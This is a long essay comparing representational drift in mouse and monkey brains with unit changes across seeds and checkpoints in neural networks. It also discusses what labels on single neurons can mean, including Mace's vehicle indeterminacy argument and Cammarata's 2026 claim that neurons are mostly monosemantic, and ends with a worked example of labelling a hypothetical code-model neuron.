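Two networks trained from different seeds are like two mice that have learned the same maze. Each pair shares a general plan and similar experience, but each individual forms its own connections. A unit in one individual has no known counterpart in the other, so researchers have to choose a rule for matching units.

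The parallel is imperfect, partly because animals differ from each other in more ways than networks trained from different seeds do. Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025), in *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, note that the number of neurons in the human neocortex can vary by up to a factor of two between people. Networks that differ only in their seed have the same number of hidden neurons.

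But researchers can sort the brain's neurons into types by their shape, gene activity and electrical properties, and different brains share these types. *Neuronal Identity as an Organizational Basis for Analyzing Neural Population Dynamics* (2026) groups neurons by such properties and analyses the activity of the groups. The method can decode behaviour and stimuli in animals it was not trained on, without matching individual neurons. A label for a type of neuron may therefore apply to another animal even when a label for a single neuron does not. The hidden neurons in a layer usually all apply the same function and differ only in their weights, so researchers have no independent marker for sorting them.

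### Aligning activity across animals

If seeds are like animals, different animals should share patterns of population activity even though their neurons don't correspond one to one. Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested this in the motor cortex in *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*. Three monkeys moved a handle from the centre of a workspace to one of eight targets around it. The researchers recorded 21 sessions, averaging 63 to 277 units per session depending on the monkey and the implant.

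They reduced each session's activity to the ten dimensions in which it varied most. They then aligned sessions from different monkeys using canonical correlation analysis, the method Gallego and colleagues had used to align one monkey's activity across days. The correlations after alignment were nearly as high as those between two sets of trials from a single session, and much higher than when the researchers shuffled the targets and used randomly chosen moments instead of the reaches.

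A decoder trained on one monkey's aligned activity could also predict another monkey's hand movements. It was nearly as accurate as a decoder trained and tested on the same monkey, though the difference was significant, and far more accurate than a decoder without alignment.

Monkeys making the same movement also receive similar sensations from their arms, which could make their cortical activity similar. To test this, Safaie and colleagues examined the period when two of the monkeys knew the target but had not yet moved. The monkeys' activity aligned about as well as it had during the movement. The regular circle of targets does not explain the result either, because activity also aligned when monkeys reached to random places and the researchers matched as many as 29 kinds of movement between animals.

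The similarity depended on what the animals were doing. Four mice that reached for and pulled a joystick moved less consistently than the monkeys, and their neural activity aligned less well from mouse to mouse. Neural activity also differed more between two related tasks in one monkey than between two monkeys doing the same task.

These results are strong evidence that animals can share patterns of population activity, but the 126 comparisons between monkeys come from only three pairs of animals. The ten dimensions contained only about 60% of the variation in the recorded activity. The method also requires researchers to pair similar movements. *Deep probabilistic model synthesis enables unified modeling of whole-brain neural activity* (2026), which combines recordings from several fish, warns that a related method can match states that should be separate if the animals behave differently,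 because it assumes every animal's activity has the same distribution.

Most importantly, alignment does not show whether any neuron in one monkey has a counterpart in another. *From monkeys to humans* describes a similar alignment between monkeys and explains that it is needed because they lack corresponding neurons. The method can align recordings from one monkey on different days and from two different monkeys, so successful alignment cannot show whether two recordings came from the same brain.

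Safaie and colleagues also trained artificial networks from ten random seeds to produce the monkeys' reaches. They trained further networks with an added penalty for resembling the first ones:

total loss = error in the reach + *α* × (*c*₁² + *c*₂² + *c*₃² + *c*₄²),

where *c*₁ to *c*₄ are the four strongest correlations between the two networks' activity after alignment. As *α* increased, the networks still reached accurately, but their activity aligned less well. The same behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee the same population activity. The researchers conclude that animals of one species have similar activity because evolution has given them similarly organised circuits. However, the networks were most alike without the penalty, although they had no evolutionary history and shared only an architecture, a task and a training method.

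### Do seeds and animals differ in the same way?

Thobani and colleagues compared seeds and animals using the same methods. They trained image-recognition networks from different seeds and tested how well activity in one network predicted activity in the same layer of another. Matching individual hidden neurons gave the worst predictions. Linear regression, which predicts each neuron from a weighted sum of many neurons in the other network, did better.

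The best predictions came from a method that took the networks' nonlinearity into account. If *σ* is the function that each hidden neuron applies to its summed input, the method predicts

activity in network B = *σ*(*M* × *σ*⁻¹(activity in network A)).

The mapping first undoes *σ* to recover the summed inputs in network A. A weight matrix *M*, fitted to the data, then converts these into the summed inputs in network B, and *σ* turns them back into activity. This works because the two networks' summed inputs were almost linearly related, while *σ* made the relationship between their outputs more complicated.

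The researchers then analysed recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice shown 118 visual stimuli. They predicted each mouse's neurons from the pooled neurons of the others, and the methods ranked in the same order. In human brain scans, matching again did worst, but linear regression did about as well as the nonlinear method. The scans may be too coarse to show the nonlinearity's effect.

The shared order gives limited support for treating seeds as the counterpart of individual animals. An electrode records only a small sample of a mouse's neurons, so a neuron's true partner could exist in another mouse but be missing from the recording. This would harm one-to-one matching more than regression, which can combine several partly similar neurons. Thobani and colleagues themselves question whether differences between seeds resemble those between real brains.

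*Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) places brain scans from different people in a common space, even when those people saw different images. The method trains each person's part of the model to reproduce the features of one artificial network. This training pushes the representations together, so their similarity is weaker evidence of a natural correspondence than the results from monkeys.

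### Where checkpoints differ from drift

Although checkpoints are the closest match to drift, artificial networks differ from brains in ways that affect the comparison.

Unlike a brain, which has no frozen state, a deployed model with frozen weights does not drift between uses. If a labelled hidden neuron starts behaving differently, either the inputs have changed or the developer has replaced the weights. Even dropout, which gave Aitken and colleagues their closest match to drift in mice, causes lasting change only while training continues.

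A brain also has to keep working while it changes. A mouse needs to find food every day, but a language model can perform badly for part of its training as long as it recovers. At each training step, the algorithm also calculates how every weight in the network should change to reduce the error. When a hidden neuron changes its tuning, the same calculation adjusts the weights on its outputs. Nobody has found an equivalent signal that reaches every synapse in the brain. A network's steady performance across checkpoints is therefore poor evidence that downstream neurons in the brain could follow a drifting code.

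Researchers can read an artificial network's weights exactly, which they cannot do for all the synapses in a mouse's cortex, but those readings alone don't explain why the weights change. Wilam considers five possible causes of the turnover in OpenCoder-1.5B, including weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks the weights. The developers did not publish this setting, but weight decay is probably not the main cause, because the weights measured in one layer grew by more than 80% over training. With only one training run, Wilam can't separate the effect of new learning from other changes during training.

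A more useful advantage is that researchers can copy a network, which they cannot do with a mouse's brain. They can train two copies from the same checkpoint, change one thing in one of them, and attribute any difference beyond normal variation between runs to that change.

The last difference is in what counts as stable behaviour. Wilam's measured loss levelled off early, but only for a small part of what the model does. Where Python's grammar determines the next token, the loss was about 0.09 nats, which leaves little to learn. Just after `for x`, where several continuations are possible, the loss was 0.55 to 0.59 nats. Predicting each continuation at its exact frequency in the test prompts would give a loss of 0.571 nats, so the model had little left to learn there either.

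The model was further from its limit when predicting later uses of a name, such as `x` inside the loop. The loss there fell from 6.0 to 2.5 nats and could still have fallen much further. In a separate branch of training with a decreasing learning rate, seven of the 23 levelled-off losses that Wilam could compare ended below their earlier floor by more than the measurement noise, although the training data had changed too. The loss on the wider training corpus kept falling throughout.

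"Stable behaviour" in OpenCoder therefore means stable loss at certain positions in Python code, at one learning rate. Animals may also keep learning other things while their measured behaviour stays stable. Driscoll and colleagues' mice ran the maze almost perfectly for weeks, but nobody measured what else they learned during that time. A network's corpus loss shows that it is still learning, but experimenters have no similar overall measure for a mouse.

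### Why did frequency slow drift in mice but not in the code model?

In both systems, we would expect units to drift more slowly in their response to things that occur often. In the piriform cortex, responses to odours that mice smelled daily drifted about half as fast as responses to unfamiliar ones. But in OpenCoder, the units that carried common Python constructs changed as fast as those that carried rare ones.

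Experience does not affect drift in the same way throughout the brain, so this is not simply a difference between brains and artificial networks. In the goggle experiment of *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, for example, experience changed only the direction of drift. Frequency did have one effect in OpenCoder. The model's responses to many constructs shrank for much of training, and they stopped shrinking about 1.2 times earlier for a construct that was ten times as common.

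One possible explanation is that OpenCoder has no equivalent of the random synaptic changes in Morales and colleagues' model, which each exposure to a familiar odour partly reverses. OpenCoder's weights change only through training. An example of a construct may pull the construct's carriers back towards a good solution, but no process separate from training moves them away between examples.

Pashakhanloo and Koulakov's theory doesn't require such a separate process, but it predicts that drift will halve only for a stimulus that makes up a large share of the training examples. The familiar odours were probably a small share of what the mice smelled each day, so repair of random synaptic changes would explain a twofold difference more easily.

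The time between exposures could also matter. The benefit of familiarity disappeared when Schoonover and colleagues reduced exposure from daily to every eighth day, and in simulations by Morales and colleagues, drift slowed gradually as the interval was shortened from eight days to one. A language model rarely has such gaps. Each OpenCoder training step covers 4.19 million tokens, so even a construct that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about four times per step. Rare and common constructs may both occur often enough for any stabilising effect to have reached its limit.

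The measurements also differ. Schoonover and colleagues measured the angle between population responses, whereas Wilam counted how many neurons stayed in a set. A response could rotate more slowly without keeping more of its strongest neurons. Wilam has a graded response for every neuron at each checkpoint, so calculating angles would be an easy way to check this.

Finally, the experimenters chose which odours the mice smelled daily, but nobody assigned frequencies to the Python constructs. Common constructs may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as appearing in more varied code, and these differences could hide an effect of frequency.

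A controlled experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could make several copies of a model at one checkpoint and randomly choose some constructs to make more common in one copy's training data and rarer in another's. They could then compare each construct with itself across copies. In other copies, a construct could appear in the same total number of examples, but in bursts separated by thousands of steps. The researchers could then repeat the experiment while adding small random changes to the weights, larger for stronger weights, to imitate unstable synapses.

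If frequent constructs drifted more slowly only when the weights also changed at random, OpenCoder's lack of synaptic noise would explain why it differs from the mice. If long gaps sped up drift without added noise, spacing would be the better explanation. If frequency slowed drift even without noise or long gaps, differences between constructs probably hid the effect in Wilam's data. Wilam proposes a different experiment, training one model twice on the same corpus, once with a constant learning rate and once with a decreasing one. That would show how the learning rate affects turnover, but not how frequency affects drift.

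## What can a label on a single unit still mean?

Because a unit may change, anyone who labels it has to decide what the label describes. It might describe the unit only on the day of the test. Some researchers would instead assign the meaning to a whole population, or define it by how downstream circuits use the unit's activity. Others defend ordinary labels on single units, and a researcher who had helped to undermine such labels joined them in October 2026.

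### Labels with a date

On the most cautious view, a label is true of a unit at a particular time. "This cell has a place field in the middle of the track" can be true at one time and false later without anyone having made a mistake.

The best argument for this view is that one day's experiments can establish the claim. In the discussion of *On Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, the philosopher Caitlin Mace lists the criteria neuroscientists commonly use to decide whether a pattern of activity represents something. The pattern must occur when the thing does. Blocking the pattern must weaken the behaviour that depends on it, and recreating it must produce that behaviour. The hypothesis must also fit the other available data. Mace adds persistence as a possible fifth criterion, but only for some kinds of pattern.

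Few experiments have met the causal criteria for a single unit. Driscoll and colleagues silenced a patch of cortex, and Wilam removed 7,373 hidden neurons at a time. In Wilam's final checkpoint, this raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats, or about 0.00005 nats per neuron if each contributed equally. Removing one neuron may also have no effect because another does the same job, so a null result doesn't refute the label.

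A more practical objection is that a label is of little use if it may stop being accurate, because people label units to make predictions. Someone who uses a hidden neuron to monitor a language model, for example, needs the label to hold after the next round of training.

Researchers can respond to drift by measuring how quickly labels stop being accurate and by retesting them. A cell that fails one test may pass a later one. In the recordings of Ziv et al., about 25% of cells with a place field had one five days later, and about 15% had one after thirty days. If the losses had been permanent and had continued at the five-day rate, only about 0.02% would have had one after thirty days. A researcher should therefore suspend a place cell's label after a failed test rather than discard it.

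### Meaning in the population

If labels on units stop being correct over time, we can label something that lasts longer. In the visual cortex and in Peters and colleagues' maze, the geometry of population activity changed much less than single neurons did. SAEs trained from different seeds also covered similar subspaces, even though their latents did not match. In these cases, a label on the geometry or the subspace could have stayed correct.

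Work on artificial vision also shows that looking at neurons one by one can miss features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to an image-recognition network and finds curve features that earlier researchers had missed when they studied it neuron by neuron. A single direction may also be too small a unit. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire describes a rabbit feature in a vision model that occupies a few dimensions, with rabbit ears in one place and the rabbit's face in another.

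A researcher who studies populations instead of single units still has to choose how many dimensions to keep and how to decide whether two patterns are the same. Suppose ten out of 100 neurons respond to a tone in January and ten respond in March, but only five neurons are in both groups. Half of the original neurons no longer respond, although the share of neurons that respond is the same. Whether the geometry has changed depends on what happened to the responses to other sounds. In the olfactory cortex, the geometry drifted too.

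Mace (2025) develops this objection in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*. Philosophers call a physical state that carries a meaning the *vehicle*, and the meaning its *content*. In the written word "cat", the ink is the vehicle and the animal is the content. Philosophers have long debated content, such as whether a neuron in a frog responds to flies, food or small moving black dots. Mace asks instead which physical pattern is the vehicle.

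Some philosophers hold that vehicles are real even if their content is partly a matter of interpretation. One reason is that scientists seem to find the same vehicle on different days, in different brains and with different instruments, so it is unlikely to be an artefact of one method. Mace replies that finding a pattern again requires a rule for what counts as the same pattern, and neuroscience has no agreed rule. Requiring exactly the same neurons and connections would be too strict, since connections change from moment to moment within one brain. For a single neuron, the vehicle might be individual spikes, a sequence of spikes or the average firing rate, and each would need its own standard of similarity.

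Better instruments alone do not solve the problem, because researchers can check that an instrument detects real vehicles only if they already know which patterns are vehicles. If researchers manipulate a pattern and the animal's behaviour changes, that is evidence that something in the pattern has an effect, but current brain interventions are too coarse to show exactly what.

Mace describes how neuroscientists *coarse-grain* patterns, for example by smoothing a neuron's spikes or averaging across animals, until the patterns are similar enough to match. Readers do something like this when they recognise "cat" and "CAT" as the same word. In 2007, Nicholas Shea proposed standards for grouping patterns in artificial networks, and Mace adapts them to the brain. A good grouping should pick out a property that helps the system perform the task, and ignore the details of individual units. It should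 also apply to other systems that do the same task and help to explain how they do it.

However, a researcher who ignores details may miss some that affect how the brain works, or group patterns that the brain treats differently. Mace concludes that coarse-graining justifies neuroscientists' practice but does not show that the vehicles are real. This argument counts equally against populations and single neurons, so it gives no reason to prefer either. It does not affect the more modest claim that a geometry, measured by a stated method, stayed the same for 47 days.

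### When is a changing pattern still one memory?

In the model of Kossio and colleagues, an assembly of neurons that stores a memory eventually replaces all its members. One could describe this as a single vehicle that changes its parts, or as a series of vehicles with the same content. We cannot choose between these descriptions by recording the neurons, because both fit the same activity.

Mace distinguishes two problems for *engrams*, the lasting changes in the brain that store memories. The first is *vehicle indefinity*: nobody knows where the boundaries of a vehicle, the physical structure that carries a memory, lie. If researchers add a few neurons to an ensemble, they may have a better estimate of the old vehicle, or they may have picked out a new one. The second is *vehicle disjunctivism*, uncertainty about what kind of thing the vehicle is, since rival theories place memories in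 molecules, synapses or groups of neurons.

Coarse-graining only helps researchers decide when two ensembles count as the same. For example, a researcher might treat them as the same if they contain the same percentage of a region's neurons. But this leaves open whether the memory is in the ensemble. If it is in the synapses, a change in which neurons are active may not be a change in what carries the memory.

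Mace, citing the philosopher Sarah Robins, also points out that a memory's vehicle can change without its content changing, just as a person can copy a shopping list onto new paper without changing the items on it. Drift is therefore not proof that a memory has changed, and the vehicle may have changed even when recall is steady.

A defender of population-level meaning could reply by stipulating that a series of patterns counts as one memory if the same event evokes each of them, each has the same effect on behaviour, and each develops gradually from the one before. Experimenters can test this rule's consequences. Silencing the current members of the assembly should impair recall, while silencing neurons that have left it should not. The defender can then still speak of one memory, but must admit that the researcher's rule partly determines what counts as one.

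Mace notes that experimenters cannot hold the rest of the brain constant while they change one component. This problem is smaller in artificial networks, where they can change one hidden neuron's activity, leave the others in that layer unchanged, and calculate the effect exactly. They still have to choose whether to treat hidden neurons, SAE latents or subspaces as the vehicles of representation.

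### Meaning as what the readout does with a unit

Another way to choose is to ask what the rest of the system uses. For Mace, neural representations have properties that a downstream area is sensitive to and uses to respond in a relevant way to some outside condition. A unit can respond selectively to a stimulus without playing this role, for instance if its readout weight is zero. On this view, the unit's activity would not represent the stimulus for the network, even though an experimenter could use it to learn about the stimulus.

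The best argument for defining a unit's meaning by its downstream readout is that this allows the unit to be wrong. Suppose a mouse has learned that a tone predicts a shock, and a downstream neuron makes it freeze whenever unit 3 fires. Overnight, unit 3 stops responding to the tone and starts responding to a harmless bell. The next morning the bell rings, unit 3 fires and the mouse freezes. If tuning determined meaning, unit 3 would now mean "bell" and its firing would be correct. Under the readout definition, unit 3 still means "shock tone" and its firing is a false alarm, which explains why the mouse froze at a harmless sound.

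But an adaptive readout will soon weaken the connection from unit 3, which will change the unit's meaning again. A label based on the readout can therefore become wrong when either the unit or the readout changes. Two downstream neurons may also give the same unit opposite weights, so that its firing is evidence for the tone in one and against it in the other.

A label on a single unit could still mean something if it named the neurons that receive the unit's signal, as in "unit 3 signals the shock tone to the neurons that control freezing". Changes in readout can also compensate for changes in tuning. If the downstream neuron shifts its weights from unit 3 to whichever units now respond to the tone, the mouse still freezes at the right sound. The role of signalling the tone lasts, but different units fill it at different times.

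Neuroscientists cannot yet apply this definition to drift in the cortex, because it requires recordings of the drifting population, the neurons that read it and the synapses between them. In language models, researchers can read the outgoing weights directly. A neuron like the one in GPT-2 that raises the probability of years can have one label for the text that activates it and another for its effect on the output. Researchers should keep these labels separate, since either may change without the other.

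### Is the content only a gloss?

The philosopher Frances Egan offers a different way out in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. She holds that vehicles and the computations they perform are real, but that the content is an explanatory gloss, something scientists add to make the computation intelligible. Her position, as Mace and Roskies set it out in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, has three parts, which a place cell can illustrate:

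- A *realization function* picks out the physical states that matter, such as the cell's firing rate.
- An *interpretation function* maps those states onto mathematics, so that the cell's firing becomes one term in a weighted sum.
- An *intentional gloss* connects the mathematics to the outside world, as in "this cell signals the middle of the track".

The gloss links the computation to the behaviour that scientists want to explain and helps them select the causes that interest them. It can also serve as a placeholder for future discoveries. But Egan does not consider it part of the theory itself. In a passage that Mace and Roskies quote, she writes that "a computational theory's commitment to meaning and intentionality is merely apparent".

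If Egan is right, drift poses no deep puzzle about meaning. When a cell loses its place field, scientists replace their gloss on it because the old one no longer helps. A complete theory would describe how the neurons and their connections have changed, but there is no further fact about what the cell means.

Mace and Roskies reply that scientists could not find the vehicles without the content. Experimenters begin with a variable such as the onset of a cue, look for neural signals that correlate with it, and provisionally treat those signals as representing it. They then revise the signal, the content and the proposed computation together, and may move from firing rates to spike timing, or from cells to a circuit. If content helps determine what counts as a vehicle, it is odd to call the vehicle real but leave the content out of the theory.

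Wilam's carrier sets are a good example of this dependence, because Wilam could identify a set only after choosing a construct, writing prompts for it, and measuring how neurons responded.

Egan could answer that how scientists find something does not settle what it is. Mace and Roskies concede that a finished theory might describe in purely causal terms what some neural tissue does, but object that this would leave out an essential part of the science. Egan's answer is more convincing for artificial networks than for the brain. An artificial network's architecture already specifies the hidden neurons and their weights, and a computer runs the whole calculation without using any labels. Experimenters studying the brain still depend on content to decide which activity to measure. Mace and Roskies expect Egan's position to collapse into either treating vehicles as pragmatically as content or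 treating both as real.

### The case for single units

Some single units can still have durable labels. Neurons in the mouse visual cortex kept their preferred orientations for weeks, and a few hidden neurons in artificial networks recur across training runs. Removing the units that currently carry a construct also makes a model's predictions worse.

Single hidden neurons can also describe a model's behaviour efficiently. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the hidden neurons of language models are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and they use the neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's behaviour. If researchers can explain a behaviour with as few neurons as SAE latents, they may not need to train an SAE, whose latents can depend on its random seed.

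Designers can also make neurons easier to label. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only the most active neurons pass on their activity. For each of 100 randomly chosen neurons, GPT-4o-mini read the texts that activated the neuron most and wrote a description. It then used the description to sort 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron, and was right 86.6% of the time. That is 43% better than its result for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well (about 61%, where guessing would give 50%). One neuron in the sparse model responds to text about loud noises, and another to the moral at the end of a story.

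The obvious objection is that the neurons that recur across seeds are a small, selected group, only 1 to 4% of those that Gurnee and colleagues examined in GPT-2. Even a careful study of easily interpreted neurons can label them correctly and still miss other features. *Curve Detectors*, an early article on InceptionV1, argues that certain neurons there respond to curves and that any secondary function would have to be rare. This may well be true of those neurons, but SAEs later revealed other curve features in the same network.

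A defender of single-unit labels can reply that labeling one unit doesn't require a complete list, only a test that separates units with a clear meaning from the rest. How many units would pass is an empirical question, and one researcher now thinks nearly all of them might.

### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published an essay with this title. He had helped to popularise the opposite view, that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than its activity has dimensions, so the features cannot each have their own neuron (*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*).

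A standard example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote presented it as a mixture of unrelated concepts, but he now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also excite it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

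The new label, "V-shape detector", is better than "cats and cars" because it covers cases that the old one does not. But it is easy to find a common feature in a few pictures after seeing them. A stricter test would fix the label first, then use it to predict the neuron's response to new images, including plain V shapes and cats with rounded faces. According to Head Topics, a 30 October revision clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is their common feature. If a cat's face excites the neuron more than a plain V of the same size and angle, the new label is also incomplete.

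Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of the essay's argument in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron develops new meanings that grow out of earlier ones. One language-model neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another fired mostly on "pr" but also on apparently random strings in web addresses, which Cammarata decoded into words with "pr". This example is more persuasive than the V shape, because decoding a string leaves less room for interpretation than describing a picture.

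Cammarata and his colleagues also audited Qwen3-32B, a large open language model. By their estimate, about nine in ten *neuron poles* (presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, though many also have minor, related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In the older GPT-2 XL, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, he and others at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons.

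The 1.7% and 70% figures measure different things, so the rise from one to the other doesn't measure progress. The 1.7% appears to count the 5,203 neurons for which a short explanation captured more than half of the variation in activity. A neuron could fail that test and still have one main meaning. For example, `for` loops might account for 40% of the variation in a neuron's activity, and many weak responses to other kinds of repetition might account for the rest. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to comparing the 1.7% with the 90% for Qwen. Sampling error is a smaller concern, at about four percentage points either way for a sample of 500.

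Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda also doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture. Two neurons with clear labels might together do something that neither label describes. Cammarata replies that understanding compounds, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could plausibly be doing. That could reduce the problem, but he describes the essay as a working hypothesis and the audit as preliminary, and a technical companion paper has yet to appear.

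The essay makes a serious case for interpreting individual neurons, but mainly for labels that apply to one trained model. A neuron with one clear meaning can have no counterpart in a model trained from another seed, and its meaning can change with more training.

If neurons mostly grow by adding offshoots during training, as recursive generalization suggests, an old label should become incomplete but not false. In OpenCoder, though, neurons that left a construct's carrier set usually responded less to that construct than before. This turnover doesn't refute Cammarata's idea, because the sets include thousands of weak responders. A better test would be to find neurons with one clear function at an early checkpoint and check whether they still have it at later ones.

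### Rewriting one label

Suppose a researcher writes that "neuron 812 detects for-loops" in a language model for code. Each layer has a neuron 812, so the researcher must first specify the layer, model and checkpoint, such as layer 10 of the model trained from seed 1, after 200,000 steps.

The researcher then collects Python files that were not used to choose the label and counts the neuron as active when its activation exceeds 1.0. The neuron is active at 460 of 500 `for` statements (92%), 200 of 500 list comprehensions (40%) and 10 of 500 other positions (2%). List comprehensions also use the word `for`, but the label "for-loops" does not clearly include them.

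How common `for` statements are among the examples matters as much as the hit rate. When `for` statements and other positions are equally common, 98% of the neuron's activity occurs at `for` statements. In ordinary code, perhaps only 50 of every 10,000 positions are `for` statements. The neuron would be active at about 46 of them and at 2% of the other 9,950 positions, or 199. Only 19% of its activity would then occur at `for` statements. The label would still predict well when the neuron is active, but inferring a `for` statement from the neuron's activity would usually be wrong. A test with equal numbers of active and silent examples, like the one for the sparse model above, cannot reveal this problem.

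To test whether the model uses the neuron, the researcher sets the neuron's activity to its average and measures the probability of the colon that ends a `for` statement. The probability falls from 91% to 89%, a larger fall than for 198 of 200 comparison neurons in the same layer. Raising the neuron's activity where no colon belongs increases the probability of a colon from 1% to 3%. The neuron therefore contributes to the prediction, but the model predicts the colon almost as well without it.

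Finally, the researcher compares the model with five others trained from different seeds and repeats the response test at later checkpoints. These results complete the label:

| What the label must state | For neuron 812 |
|---|---|
| Model and unit | Imaginary code model, seed 1, layer 10, neuron 812 |
| Checkpoint | Step 200,000; still active at 90% of `for` statements at step 220,000, but at only 35% by step 300,000 |
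| Test distribution | New Python files, with 500 `for` statements, 500 list comprehensions and 500 other positions |
| Response | Active at 92%, 40% and 2% of these |
| Causal evidence | Replacing its activity lowers the probability of the correct colon from 91% to 89%; raising it makes a wrong colon more likely |
| Recurrence across seeds | Two of five other models have a neuron whose activity correlates with it above 0.5 |

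A short version might read: "At step 200,000, neuron 812 in layer 10 responds to most `for` statements and some list comprehensions in Python, and slightly raises the probability of a colon. Two of five other seeds produced a similar neuron." This version drops the word "detects" because it suggests that activity reliably indicates a loop.

A researcher labeling a cortical neuron would name the animal and session date instead of the model and checkpoint. They would also record how the software matched the cell across days and what the animal was doing. The causal entry would often be empty because most experiments silence many neurons at once. The recurrence entry would usually have to describe a type of neuron instead of a single cell.
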